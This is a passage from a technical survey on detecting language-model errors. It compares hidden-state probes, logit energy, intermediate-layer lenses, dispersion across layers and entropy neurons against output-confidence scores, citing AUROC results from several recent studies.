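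The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state two thirds of the way through the network, averaged over all the answer's tokens. Wang fixed the layer and the averaging in advance. Wang compared the probe with four output scores: P(True), the mean log-probability over the whole response, and the mean and minimum log-probability over the final answer. Wang also trained a *supervised combination* of the four scores on the same labels as the probe, tried three kinds of classifier for it, and reported the best, which favours this baseline.

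A further probe read only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The AUROCs on unanimous FinQA answers were:

| Model | Best output score | Supervised combination | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

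The probe on the answer beats the best single output score by 0.13 to 0.15 and the combination by 0.11 to 0.16, and chance can't plausibly explain any of these differences. Compared with its results over all answers, the probe loses little or nothing for Qwen (0.79 over all answers) and Gemma (0.78), but drops from 0.76 to 0.70 for Llama.

The probe has most of its lead before the answer begins. The model hasn't done any arithmetic by then, so this part of the signal can't reflect an arithmetic error and must concern the question and the document. Using hidden states from the answer adds 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma and nothing measurable for Llama.

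Among *unsure* FinQA answers, the probe's lead over the combination shrinks to between 0.02 and 0.07, and only the lead for Qwen is clearly above zero. On TAT-QA, the combination beats the probe on unsure answers for all three models. The probe also leads the best output score on TAT-QA's unanimous answers, by 0.06 to 0.12, but each comparison has only 44 to 74 wrong answers, and two of the three leads could easily be due to chance.

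### How much of the lead the text explains

Wang ran the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and its AUROC over all answers was still 0.625. Random layers preserve some information about the text, so a probe can pick up surface features that go with errors, perhaps the type of question or the length of the response. This AUROC is about as high as that of the best output scores on unanimous answers. The baseline for the trained models' probes should therefore be 0.625, not 0.5, which leaves a gain of 0.14 for Qwen, 0.13 for Gemma and 0.08 for Llama. The comparison is rough, because Wang trained the random copy's probe on only 800 questions and its result covers all answers instead of the unanimous ones.

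The output scores had no access to those surface features, and Wang tested no classifier that reads the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tests one that uses eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks and where the final answer appears. This classifier detected failures with an AUROC of 0.78 on a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 on an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.81 for a probe on either model. The probe did slightly better, and adding its score to the text features improved detection further.

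Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a similar limit with a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. On logic puzzles, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the log-probability of those tokens. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, log-probability combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states to that baseline raised the AUROC by about 0.05, but the test was too small to confirm the gain.

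Difficulty doesn't fully explain the result in that experiment. When Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe ranked the right one higher in 74 percent of 73 pairs.

Wang's probe also passed some checks on its independence from confidence. The part of its score that a linear formula couldn't predict from all the confidence measures still had a correlation of 0.23 to 0.38 with correctness on FinQA. The models sometimes reply that the filing doesn't contain the figure. These replies count as wrong answers and are easy to spot, but leaving them out changed the probe's lead by only about 0.01.

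Training the probe on FinQA and testing it on TAT-QA, or the reverse, lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16. A transferred probe usually did worse than the output scores on the new task, even though both datasets consist of questions about company accounts.

### Which errors it finds, and how many

Wang sorted the unanimous wrong answers on FinQA by comparing the written reasoning with the official solution. In a *computation error*, the model finds all the right figures but combines them wrongly. In a *selection error*, at least one of the right figures is missing, for instance because the model read the wrong year. In a *sign error*, only the plus or minus is wrong. The AUROCs cover the range across the three models:

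| Type of error | Share of confident errors | Probe | Combined output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 38–53% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Selection | 27–38% | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Sign | 11–12% | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |

The probe helps most when the model reads the document correctly but misuses the figures. The remaining errors are mostly abstentions, which both methods detect well, and answers with the wrong power of ten, where the probe has no consistent advantage.

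For a company that checks answers by hand, the practical question is how many errors its reviewers find in a fixed amount of time. Wang ranked the FinQA answers by each score and counted the errors among the most suspicious 20 percent. Reviewing a random 20 percent would find 20 percent of the errors of any kind. The shares found, in percent, were:

| Model and errors | P(True) | Combined output scores | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
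|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all | 37 | 38 | 38 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B, confident | 23 | 25 | 38 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all | 36 | 38 | 33 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, confident | 7 | 11 | 30 | 26 |
| Gemma-2-9B, all | 32 | 38 | 39 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B, confident | 22 | 22 | 34 | 33 |

Qwen gets about 300 of every 1,000 FinQA answers wrong. A reviewer who checks 200 answers would find about 60 errors by choosing at random, 111 with P(True), 114 with the combined scores and 135 with the probe. With a perfect ranking, all 200 would be errors. For the same amount of reviewing, the reviewer finds about 20 more errors with the probe than with the combined scores, but more than half of the 300 errors remain.

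Output scores are worse than random choice at finding Llama's confident errors, because they rank the visibly doubtful answers first. Reviewing those answers first is reasonable for Llama, since they contain most of its errors and the probe finds no more errors overall than the combined scores do. Wang also tried using part of the review budget on doubtful answers and the rest on answers the probe flagged. At a 20 percent budget, this did not reliably improve on ranking by the probe alone.

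### A fitted entropy score can do as well

On the physics problems in *Confidence Without Cause*, a probe had no clear advantage over entropy. The label there is whether the model is sensitive to an irrelevant detail, not whether its answer is wrong. Each family of problems has four versions that differ only in that detail, for example the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. A family counts as sensitive if changing the detail lowers the log-probability of the right answer by at least 0.5 nats, which makes that answer about 40 percent less likely. Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive on half of the 140 labeled families.

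The probe had a slightly higher AUROC than the fitted entropy score, but the 95 percent interval for the difference, −0.074 to 0.141, includes zero. The probe's AUROC of 0.760 was also the best result among 28 layers. Its mean squared error was slightly lower, at 0.204 against 0.214. But at a threshold that wrongly flags 10 percent of the stable families, the entropy classifier missed 64 percent of the sensitive ones, while a monitor that used hidden states missed 71 percent. Adding hidden states to a combination of nine other measurements raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but this difference was also not quite clear.

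The size of the probe's advantage depends on the baseline. It would seem to be 0.11 over a classifier that saw only the words of the problem, which reached 0.651. *Confidence Without Cause* recommends comparing any probe with a fitted uncertainty score on the same examples, since that shows an operator whether reading activations is worth the effort. Wang's result on FinQA is strong by this standard, because the supervised combination is a fitted score. But that combination has only four inputs, none of which is entropy, and a classifier trained on the full output distribution might do better.

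### Uncertain errors, confident errors and abstentions

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a probe with the entropy of the first answer token on 4,000 short factual questions. The three models could reply "I don't know". Each gave one answer by choosing the most likely token at every step, followed by five sampled answers, which define these categories:

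| Category | First answer | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-available error | Wrong | At least one is right |
| Uncertain error | Wrong | None is right, and at most two repeat the first answer |
| Confident error | Wrong | None is right, and at least four repeat the first answer |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | Any |

Errors that exactly three samples repeat form a small separate group. The probe took the hidden state just before the answer as input and had been trained to predict whether any of the six answers would be right.

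Entropy separated uncertain errors from confident ones better than the probe did, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87 against 0.59 to 0.71. The difference was clear for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen. Entropy's advantage is unsurprising because the two types of error differ in how often the model repeats itself, which entropy measures fairly directly and the probe was not trained to predict. The test only compared errors with each other, so it doesn't show whether either score can distinguish a confident error from a correct answer.

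When the test included abstentions, the probe predicted whether a right answer was available better than entropy did, by 0.09 to 0.37. Entropy at the first token is low when a model confidently abstains with "I don't know", so it doesn't distinguish the abstention from a confident answer. But abstentions can be recognized without a monitor. Among wrong answers alone, the probe still beat entropy for Llama and Gemma, though neither score worked well and each model had at most 71 knowledge-available errors.

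In a side experiment that comes closer to what a monitor has to do, Sadeghi and Becker set an entropy threshold that flags about 10 percent of the correct answers. It flagged 63 to 88 percent of the uncertain errors and 22 to 41 percent of the confident ones. Entropy is therefore still somewhat useful for answers that the model usually repeats, but at this threshold it misses most of the confident errors.

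Confident errors were also harder to prevent. When Sadeghi and Becker pushed the hidden states in a direction associated with not knowing the answer, abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors but by only 2 to 5 on confident ones.

### What a probe costs

Running a probe takes very little computation. Wang's probe uses a running average of the hidden states and one weighted sum of about 4,000 numbers per answer, while a model of this size performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations to generate a single token. P(True) requires a second pass over the question, the document and the answer, and measuring agreement requires generating eight more answers.

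Most of the work in training a probe is collecting labelled errors. A program could grade Wang's numerical answers, so collecting thousands of examples took only computing time. Obeso and colleagues needed web searches to label their long answers, and their training set has about 25,000 responses. Because a probe may fail on a related task, an operator will probably need new labels for each use.

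Labels that are easy to collect can also measure the wrong thing. Kirin found that 61 percent of a model's answers to school arithmetic problems counted as correct when the model could write at most 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94 percent of the answers that the grader could read were correct. Many of the original "errors" were unfinished answers, so a probe trained on them would partly learn to predict which solutions run long.

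A probe also needs access to activations, which the customers of commercial models don't have. They can use P(True) and whatever token probabilities the provider returns. The companies that run these models do have access, and Wang notes that some already use probes to screen live traffic for safety. Customers could run the finished text through an open model and probe that model's activations, much as Tan and colleagues did with a second model, though this requires an extra pass over the text. The adapter-based probes of Obeso and colleagues usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when used on another model's answers.

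### When adding one pays

A probe is most useful when a model tends to repeat its mistakes. On all of Qwen's FinQA answers, agreement among eight resamples had an AUROC of 0.65, and the probe had 0.79. For Llama, whose wrong answers usually vary, agreement had 0.82 and the probe 0.76. An operator who has the compute to generate eight extra answers might therefore choose a probe for Qwen and resampling for Llama.

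Combining a probe with output scores can also help. In Wang's tests over all answers, adding the output scores to the probe raised its AUROC in five of the six combinations of model and question set, and the combination beat the output scores alone by 0.04 to 0.09 on FinQA. A probe adds less when an operator has already drawn several samples. Kirin found that a probe on early reasoning added nothing measurable to a baseline that included how far the finished samples agreed, and Phillips and colleagues got more consistent gains from adding a probe to log-probability than to semantic entropy.

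An operator can determine whether a probe helps on the intended task only by using labelled examples from that task, and more of them than most teams are likely to have. With 329 to 1,137 confident errors per model, Wang's 95 percent intervals for the probe's lead were 0.05 to 0.10 wide. With 44 to 74 errors, they were 0.15 to 0.22 wide, too imprecise to distinguish a large improvement from none.

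## Which other internal signals carry information that the output scores drop?

Correctness probes need labelled errors from almost the same task, so researchers have looked for internal signals that need fewer labels or none. They have tried the overall size of the logits, the predictions read from intermediate layers, and the spread of the hidden states across layers. Others have studied the neurons that adjust a model's confidence. Nearly all the tests count every kind of error, so a good result may come mostly from errors that entropy would have caught.

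### The size of the logits

Softmax ignores the common level of the logits, so 4.585, 0 and 0 give the same output distribution as 14.585, 10 and 10. An *energy score* tells them apart:

E = −T ln Σᵢ exp(zᵢ/T)

At temperature T = 1, the energy is −4.605 for the first set of logits and −14.605 for the second. Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score in 2020 for recognizing inputs unlike a classifier's training data. Lower energy means a more familiar input. *D²HScore* (2025) gives a version for language models that averages the energy over the tokens of an answer.

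*E-LANG* (2022) shows how MSP loses this information. With T = 1,

ln MSP = largest logit + E

which is 4.585 − 4.605 = −0.020 in the first case and 14.585 − 14.605 = −0.020 in the second. If a familiar input raises the largest logit and lowers the energy by the same amount, MSP doesn't change.

It isn't obvious that the common level of the logits should carry information, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and doesn't directly push that level up or down. The level may still correlate with how familiar an input is, as a by-product of how the network computes its logits, but a correlation that arises this way could easily differ between tasks.

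Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, compared energy directly with entropy. The AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | Multilingual arithmetic | Competition mathematics | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.670 |
| Energy | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.680 |

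The averages are almost equal, but energy is much better on mathematics and much worse on factual questions. An operator would need labelled examples to choose a score, which removes much of the appeal of one that needs no training.

*Semantic Energy* applies the same idea to sampled answers. It groups them by meaning, as semantic entropy does, but scores the groups using logits instead of probabilities. Two questions can therefore get different energies even if the sampled answers to each are unanimous. This makes it one of the few methods here designed for a known failure of output scores.

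### Spilled energy

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, compare the logits at two consecutive steps. By the chain rule, the probability of the next token is a fraction:

p(token | text) = p(text followed by token) / p(text)

Softmax is also a fraction, and Minut and colleagues match the two part by part. The logit of the chosen token, from the top of the softmax fraction, then measures the text up to and including that token. At the next step, the logarithm of the sum on the bottom measures the same text again. *Spilled energy* is the difference between the two measurements:

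spill = ln Σₖ exp(zₖ at the next step) − logit of the chosen token at this step

(This sign follows the paper's definitions, though the paper's written-out formula has the opposite sign.) Suppose the logits are 4.585, 0 and 0 and the model chooses the top token. If the logits at the next step are 5, 0 and 0, the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials is 5.013, and the spill is 5.013 − 4.585 = 0.428.

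The paper argues that the spill should be zero when a model has learned language correctly, so a large spill suggests an error. But the training objective doesn't require this. Adding 10 to all three logits at the next step raises the spill to 10.428 without changing any prediction, so even a perfect model could have a large spill. Rearranging the formula also shows that part of the spill is an ordinary output score:

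spill = −ln p(chosen token) + change in ln Σ exp(z) from this step to the next

In the example, the two parts are 0.020 and 0.408, and softmax drops only the second. Showing that the second part helps would require comparing the spill with the log-probability of the answer. The paper's results don't include that comparison, or one with MSP or entropy.

The spill's average AUROC over nine benchmarks was 0.73 for the instruction-tuned Llama-3 and 0.77 for the instruction-tuned Mistral. The raw logit of the answer scored 0.55 and 0.63. Probes, most of which were trained on a different benchmark from the one tested, scored 0.64 and 0.66. Unlike the raw logit, the spill did better on the tuned Llama than on the base model.

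The raw-logit baseline was weaker than it had to be. To combine scores across the tokens of an answer, the main comparison takes the lowest spill but the highest raw logit. In an appendix, the lowest raw logit reached 0.73 on the base Llama model, compared with 0.69 for the spill and 0.57 for the highest raw logit.

The sum's logarithm was also tested alone, under the name *marginal energy*. On the tuned Llama, one version had an AUROC of 0.90 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but 0.27 on mathematics. An AUROC of 0.27 means the signal is informative but points in the wrong direction, and nobody would know to reverse it without labels. The spill had less of this problem, since its lowest AUROCs were near 0.5.

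The method also works well only on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Rome" in "The capital of Italy is Rome". Elsewhere it gives false alarms, especially on punctuation and on words that begin a sentence. Restricting it to the answer raised the average AUROC by 0.24. For open-ended questions, finding those tokens required calling a second language model, so the method takes more compute than reading two sets of logits.

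In an arithmetic experiment, right and wrong sums of 13-digit numbers separated very clearly, even when the error was 10 or less. But the wrong sums were right sums with random amounts added. The models hadn't generated those digits and probably gave many of them low probabilities, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors that a model makes with confidence.

### Predictions from intermediate layers

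Every hidden state in the residual stream has the same number of entries, so the model's last step can be applied early. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does this at each layer:

pˡ = softmax(W · Norm(hˡ))

where hˡ is the hidden state at layer l, Norm is the model's final normalization, and W is the unembedding matrix. *TriLens* (2026) computes the entropy of pˡ, and also applies the lens separately to what the attention block and the feed-forward block add at each layer. The *tuned lens* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) first passes the hidden state through a small trained correction, because early layers may arrange their information differently from the last one.

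Here is how two answers with the same final probability could differ:

| Layer | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "1871", question A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Probability of "1871", question B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) suggest trusting the first kind of prediction more. They suspect that a late, drastic change means the model failed to converge on an answer.

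They tested this on *tool calls*, in which a model writes a command for another program to run. They read a complete draft of the command from each layer of three Llama models and measured how similar each draft was to the final command. A classifier trained on 1,500 labelled calls combined these similarities with the probability of the final command.

The baseline was that same probability after recalibration on the same labels, so any advantage has to come from the drafts. In the scoring, a right call earns 1, no call earns 0, and a wrong call loses an amount that depends on the risk. The software makes a call only if its expected score is positive. The average scores over all levels of risk were:

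| Model | Recalibrated confidence | With drafts from the layers | With drafts, on tools absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.118 | 0.144 | 0.096 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.063 | 0.104 | 0.073 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.057 | 0.095 | 0.049 |

This is the best evidence in this group that intermediate predictions add information beyond output confidence. Most of the advantage disappears on new tools, although the baseline, unlike the classifier, had trained on those tools. The gain doesn't show up in calibration error, which was equal or slightly lower for the recalibrated confidence.

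One of the scored settings is also close to the problem of confident errors. With a penalty of 9 for a wrong call, a call is worth making only if it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. Recalibrated confidence scored 0.000 in this setting for all three models, the same as a system that never acts. Subramani and colleagues report that the drafts gave clear improvements at high risk, but they don't give separate results for wrong calls with a high original probability.

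In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested the lenses on question answering with six models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. At each layer they recorded the entropy, the rank and log-probability of the token the model finally chose, and whether that token was among the few most likely. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict from these features whether the answer was correct. With the logit lens, its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The tuned lens did about as well.

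A random forest trained directly on hidden states reached only 0.62 to 0.77 on TriviaQA. The forest was probably a poor way to read them, because each split in a decision tree uses one entry of the hidden state, while a linear probe adds up thousands. The result therefore doesn't show that the lens extracts more information.

Liu and colleagues also trained one classifier on the final layer's features and another on the features of all the earlier layers. The earlier-layer classifier did better for every model, but the most useful single features were the final layer's entropy and the log-probability it gave the chosen token. The earlier layers also supplied far more features, and the last few of these layers predict almost the same distribution as the final one. A stricter test would add the earlier layers' features to the full final state, as Carmichael's final-layer control does for next-token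 loss.

Reading every layer through a lens takes a lot of computation. For Qwen3-1.7B, multiplying one hidden state by the unembedding matrix takes about 0.6 billion arithmetic operations. Doing so at all 28 layers takes about 17 billion, roughly five times as many as producing the token takes. So it makes sense to use the lens at only a few positions, such as the first token of an answer.

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoid this overhead by giving the hidden states of one intermediate layer to a small trained network, which adds less than 0.1 percent to the computation. They argue that the last layers drop information about confidence because the model doesn't need it to choose the next token. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the network had an AUROC of 0.87 using the question alone and 0.94 using both the question and the answer, compared with 0.78 for semantic entropy.

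Their detector is a correctness probe that transferred to new question sets better than most. With one fixed layer and the answer included, its AUROC on other question sets was mostly between 0.75 and 0.93. Intermediate layers also beat the final layer, as their explanation predicts. But they report no comparison with MSP or token entropy, so the results don't show how much of the signal was missing from the output.

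### The spread of hidden states across layers

A hidden state changes as it passes through the layers, and the path itself may indicate an error. One family of scores, called chain-of-embedding, measures how far the state moves at each layer and how sharply it turns. A version called CoE-R averages the difference:

CoE-R = (1/L) Σₗ (distance moved at layer l / total distance − angle turned at layer l / total angle)

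The totals compare the first state directly with the last. The score can be computed without labels, but it relies on right answers following the same pattern in every model. Srey and colleagues found that they don't. CoE-R's average AUROC was 0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B. On TriviaQA with the larger model, it was 0.38, so the pattern was reversed.

Srey and colleagues replaced it with two measures of how widely the states are spread, calculated for each token:

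- *Generalized variance* is the log-determinant of the states' covariance matrix, roughly the logarithm of the volume that the states fill.
- *Circular variance* measures how much their directions differ. It is 1 minus the length of the average of the states after each has been scaled to length 1.

If two states point the same way, their circular variance is 0. If they are at right angles, their average has length 0.707 and their circular variance is 0.293.

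A small network then reads these two values and the output entropy for every token in the answer. The authors kept the order of the tokens because an error may show up at only one of them. In the false sentence "Praia is a city in Portugal", for example, the generalized variance settled down after the first few words and then jumped at "Portugal". (Praia is the capital of Cape Verde.)

The average AUROCs for the two Llama models were 0.80 and 0.81, against 0.68 and 0.67 for entropy alone. This gap overstates what the spread contributes, because the network trained on labelled answers and had entropy as one of its inputs. A fairer comparison is with the hidden-state classifier of Azaria and Mitchell, which also uses labels and scored 0.75 and 0.77. The paper reports that removing any of the three inputs made the results worse, which suggests that the spread contains information beyond entropy.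 It doesn't test unanimous or high-probability errors separately.

### How a model lowers its own confidence

The entropy of a prediction depends partly on a few *entropy neurons*, whose main effect is to make the model more or less confident. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how they work in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. A neuron is one unit inside a feed-forward block that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activity.

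Entropy neurons are in the last layer and add large vectors, but in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost nothing. They therefore barely affect the logits directly. Their effect comes through the final normalization, which divides the hidden state by its overall size:

1. The neuron adds a large vector that no logit depends on.
2. The hidden state becomes longer.
3. Normalization divides everything by the greater length, so the useful part shrinks.
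4. All the logits move closer together, and the distribution becomes flatter.

Suppose the useful part of the state has length 3 and gives logits of 4.585, 0 and 0. An entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 4, so the total length becomes 5. Normalization then shrinks the useful part to three fifths of its former size, and the top logit falls to 2.751. MSP drops from 0.98 to 0.89 and entropy rises from 0.11 to 0.43 nats, but the tokens keep the same ranking. Temperature scaling with T = 1.67 would have the same effect, except that here the effective temperature can differ for every token.

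Stolfo and colleagues tested the explanation by fixing each neuron's activity at its average, both with the normalization free to change and with it held fixed. For ordinary neurons in GPT-2, holding the normalization fixed made no significant difference to the effect on the loss. For some entropy neurons, it removed most of the effect. They found such neurons in models from five families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

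*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this account. Disabling three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by more than 3 percent while changing the loss by only 0.1 percent. In a version of the model retrained to work without normalization, disabling the same neurons had almost no effect.

One neuron in GPT-2 slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong. In one example, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", but the writer had apparently misspelled the word as "Mesotheraphy". The neuron also becomes more active when a passage repeats, where a model can easily be too sure that the copy will continue exactly. Limiting the neuron's activity there reduced entropy by up to 70 percent. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) likewise found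 that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt in several models.

*Token-frequency neurons* raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, which moves the output towards or away from the overall token frequencies. A model tends towards those frequencies when it has little other information. One such neuron in Pythia 410M brings the output closer to these frequencies by suppressing common tokens, because the model otherwise predicts them more often than they occur.

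*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, before and after instruction tuning. It concludes that these neurons can't explain why tuning makes models more confident. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the paper compared the neurons' weights and not their activity, and the same neurons could be less active after tuning.

None of these studies used the neurons to detect errors. The neurons' activity could in principle add information to the output scores, since a final MSP of 0.89 might come from a doubtful prediction or from a very confident one whose confidence an entropy neuron has lowered. It is an open question whether errors are more common in one case than the other.

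### An internal record of surprise

*From Simulation to Enaction* looked for entropy and surprise in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers grouped the states at one layer into ranges by the entropy of the next-token prediction, and separately by the surprise of the token just read, then averaged each group. Each set of averages formed an orderly curve, so the hidden states represent both quantities.

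The researchers raised output entropy by pushing hidden states towards the average for high surprise, and lowered it by pushing them towards the average for low surprise. Doing the same with the representation of entropy barely changed the output.

They also kept a context fixed, added tokens with different probabilities, and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. If H is the entropy before the added token, H′ the entropy after it, and S the token's surprise, then approximately

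(H′ − H)/H = a × (S − H)/H + β

On ordinary web text, β was close to zero, so entropy stayed about the same after a token exactly as surprising as expected. In a chat format, β was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after such a token. The tuned model's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text.

An entropy threshold chosen on one kind of text will therefore not work on the other. Low entropy in a chat answer may also be partly due to the model reading its own words. If the model wrote a false name with high probability, that name has low surprise when the model reads it back, which should lower the entropy of the words that follow. The researchers didn't compare true and false answers, so this remains a prediction.

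### The signals compared

| Signal | Correctness labels | Extra computation | Errors tested | Evidence beyond output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | None, except to check where it works | Almost none | All | Mixed: better than entropy on mathematics, worse on factual questions |
| Spilled energy | None | Little, plus a second model to locate open-ended answers | All | No comparison with log-probability, MSP or entropy |
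| Logit-lens features | Thousands | Up to several times the model's own, if used at every layer | All | Earlier layers beat a few scores from the final layer |
| Drafts of tool calls | 1,500 | A lens at every layer, plus a model to compare the drafts | All | Better than recalibrated confidence, but mostly on familiar tools |
| Network on one intermediate layer | Thousands | Under 0.1 percent | All | Usually better than semantic entropy; no comparison with token scores |
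| Spread across layers | Yes | A covariance calculation per token, plus a small network | All | Better than entropy, which is also one of its inputs |
| Entropy and token-frequency neurons | None to find them | Almost none | None | They change confidence; nobody has tested them as error detectors |
| Internal surprise | None to find it | Almost none | None | It changes entropy, but the output already gives the same quantity |

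## Do hidden states register error, or only how the answer was reached?

It isn't clear what a probe detects when it identifies wrong answers. Some researchers think that a model's hidden states encode whether its answer is true. Others think the states encode only how the model produced the answer, for example by recalling facts about a familiar name or by guessing about an unfamiliar one. Guesses are wrong more often than recalled facts, so a probe that detected only guessing would still do well on most tests. But it would miss false answers that the model had recalled in the same way as true ones.

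### Right answers behind wrong ones

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, present the best-known case that models encode truth. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets, and found that much depends on which token the probe reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal is strongest at "Hartford". It is also fairly strong at the end of the question, and weaker in between. For the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the AUROCs were:

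| Score | TriviaQA | Pronoun puzzles | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best output score | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

However, the probe had no advantage on TriviaQA with the base version of Llama-3-8B, where it and the lowest token probability within the answer both scored 0.82.

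Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one the probe rated most likely to be right. On some questions, the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but also gave the right one at least once. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral answered Caerleon 29 times and the correct answer, Blaenavon, once, and the probe rated Blaenavon highest. On TriviaQA questions of this kind, the model's single most likely answer was right 11 percent of the time, a random draw from the 30 samples 15 percent, and the probe's choice 53 percent.

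A random draw is a weak comparison, though. It would find Blaenavon only once in 30 tries, while tossing a coin between the two towns would find it half the time. Even a probe that ranked the towns arbitrarily could therefore look much better than a random draw. But the probe also chose well on questions the model mostly answered correctly, which counts against this explanation. Its choice there was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a random draw, and a coin toss between different answers would have done much worse. The probe does seem to have some information about which answer is true, but the jump from 15 to 53 percent exaggerates how much. Over all TriviaQA questions, using the probe's choices raised accuracy from 63 to 71 percent, but for the base Mistral model it lowered accuracy by a point.

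Repeated errors were also hard to recognize on TriviaQA. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to distinguish each response pattern from all the others. Across the four models, the AUROC was 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers. Repeated errors were much easier to recognize on the pronoun puzzles (0.79 to 0.90), so the difficulty may be specific to recalled facts.

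Orgad and colleagues' probes mostly didn't work on tasks they weren't trained on, which is evidence against a single internal marker of truth. The probes stayed above chance on many new datasets, but they rarely did better there than a score computed from the logits alone. Even this comparison favored the probes, because Orgad and colleagues replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value. Transfer worked best between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several separate notions of truth, one for each kind of skill. But the same result would follow if the probes had learned only the features that go with mistakes on each task, and no notion of truth.

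### A value that the model doesn't use

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, induced errors on questions whose answers were in the prompt. Their prompts assign a word to one key, add a few hundred tokens of filler, assign a different word to a second key, add more filler, and then ask for the first key's word. If the first key's word is "apple" and the second's is "banana", small models often answer "banana", the more recent word.

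With 256 tokens of filler, a linear probe on the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B recovered the correct word in 73.9 percent of the trials where the model had chosen the wrong one. There were about 50 possible words, so chance was about 2 percent. With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the assignment every 128 tokens raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400.

These errors are clearly not due to missing information, but a hidden state may encode "apple" without encoding that "banana" is wrong. The probe had learned to look for the first word, which is different from judging an answer without being given the correct one. It also read the last layer, so a classifier given all the logits could probably have recovered the word too. The paper's main claims cover only synthetic tasks with the answer in the prompt, and it does not address whether a model that misnames a Welsh town has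 the right name stored somewhere.

### Familiar falsehoods

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something. They give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but it can also lead the model to wrongly give Chicago as his birthplace. If the same association produces both answers, the hidden states may look much the same.

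To test this, they gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual sentences to complete, then blocked the attention from the subject's name and measured how far the output distribution moved. A wrong answer counted as an *associated hallucination* if the distribution moved more than it did for the average correct answer, and as an *unassociated hallucination* otherwise. A wrong birthplace for an obscure person, where the name hardly affects the guess, would be unassociated. They then measured how well several scores separated each kind of error from an equal number of correct answers:

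| Score | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

The labels partly explain the first row. Blocking a name can change the output a great deal only if the name had concentrated the probability on something, so associated errors are nearly always confident. This makes them a good test of whether hidden states register error or only how the answer was reached. The probe does much worse on them than usual, as the recall view predicts.

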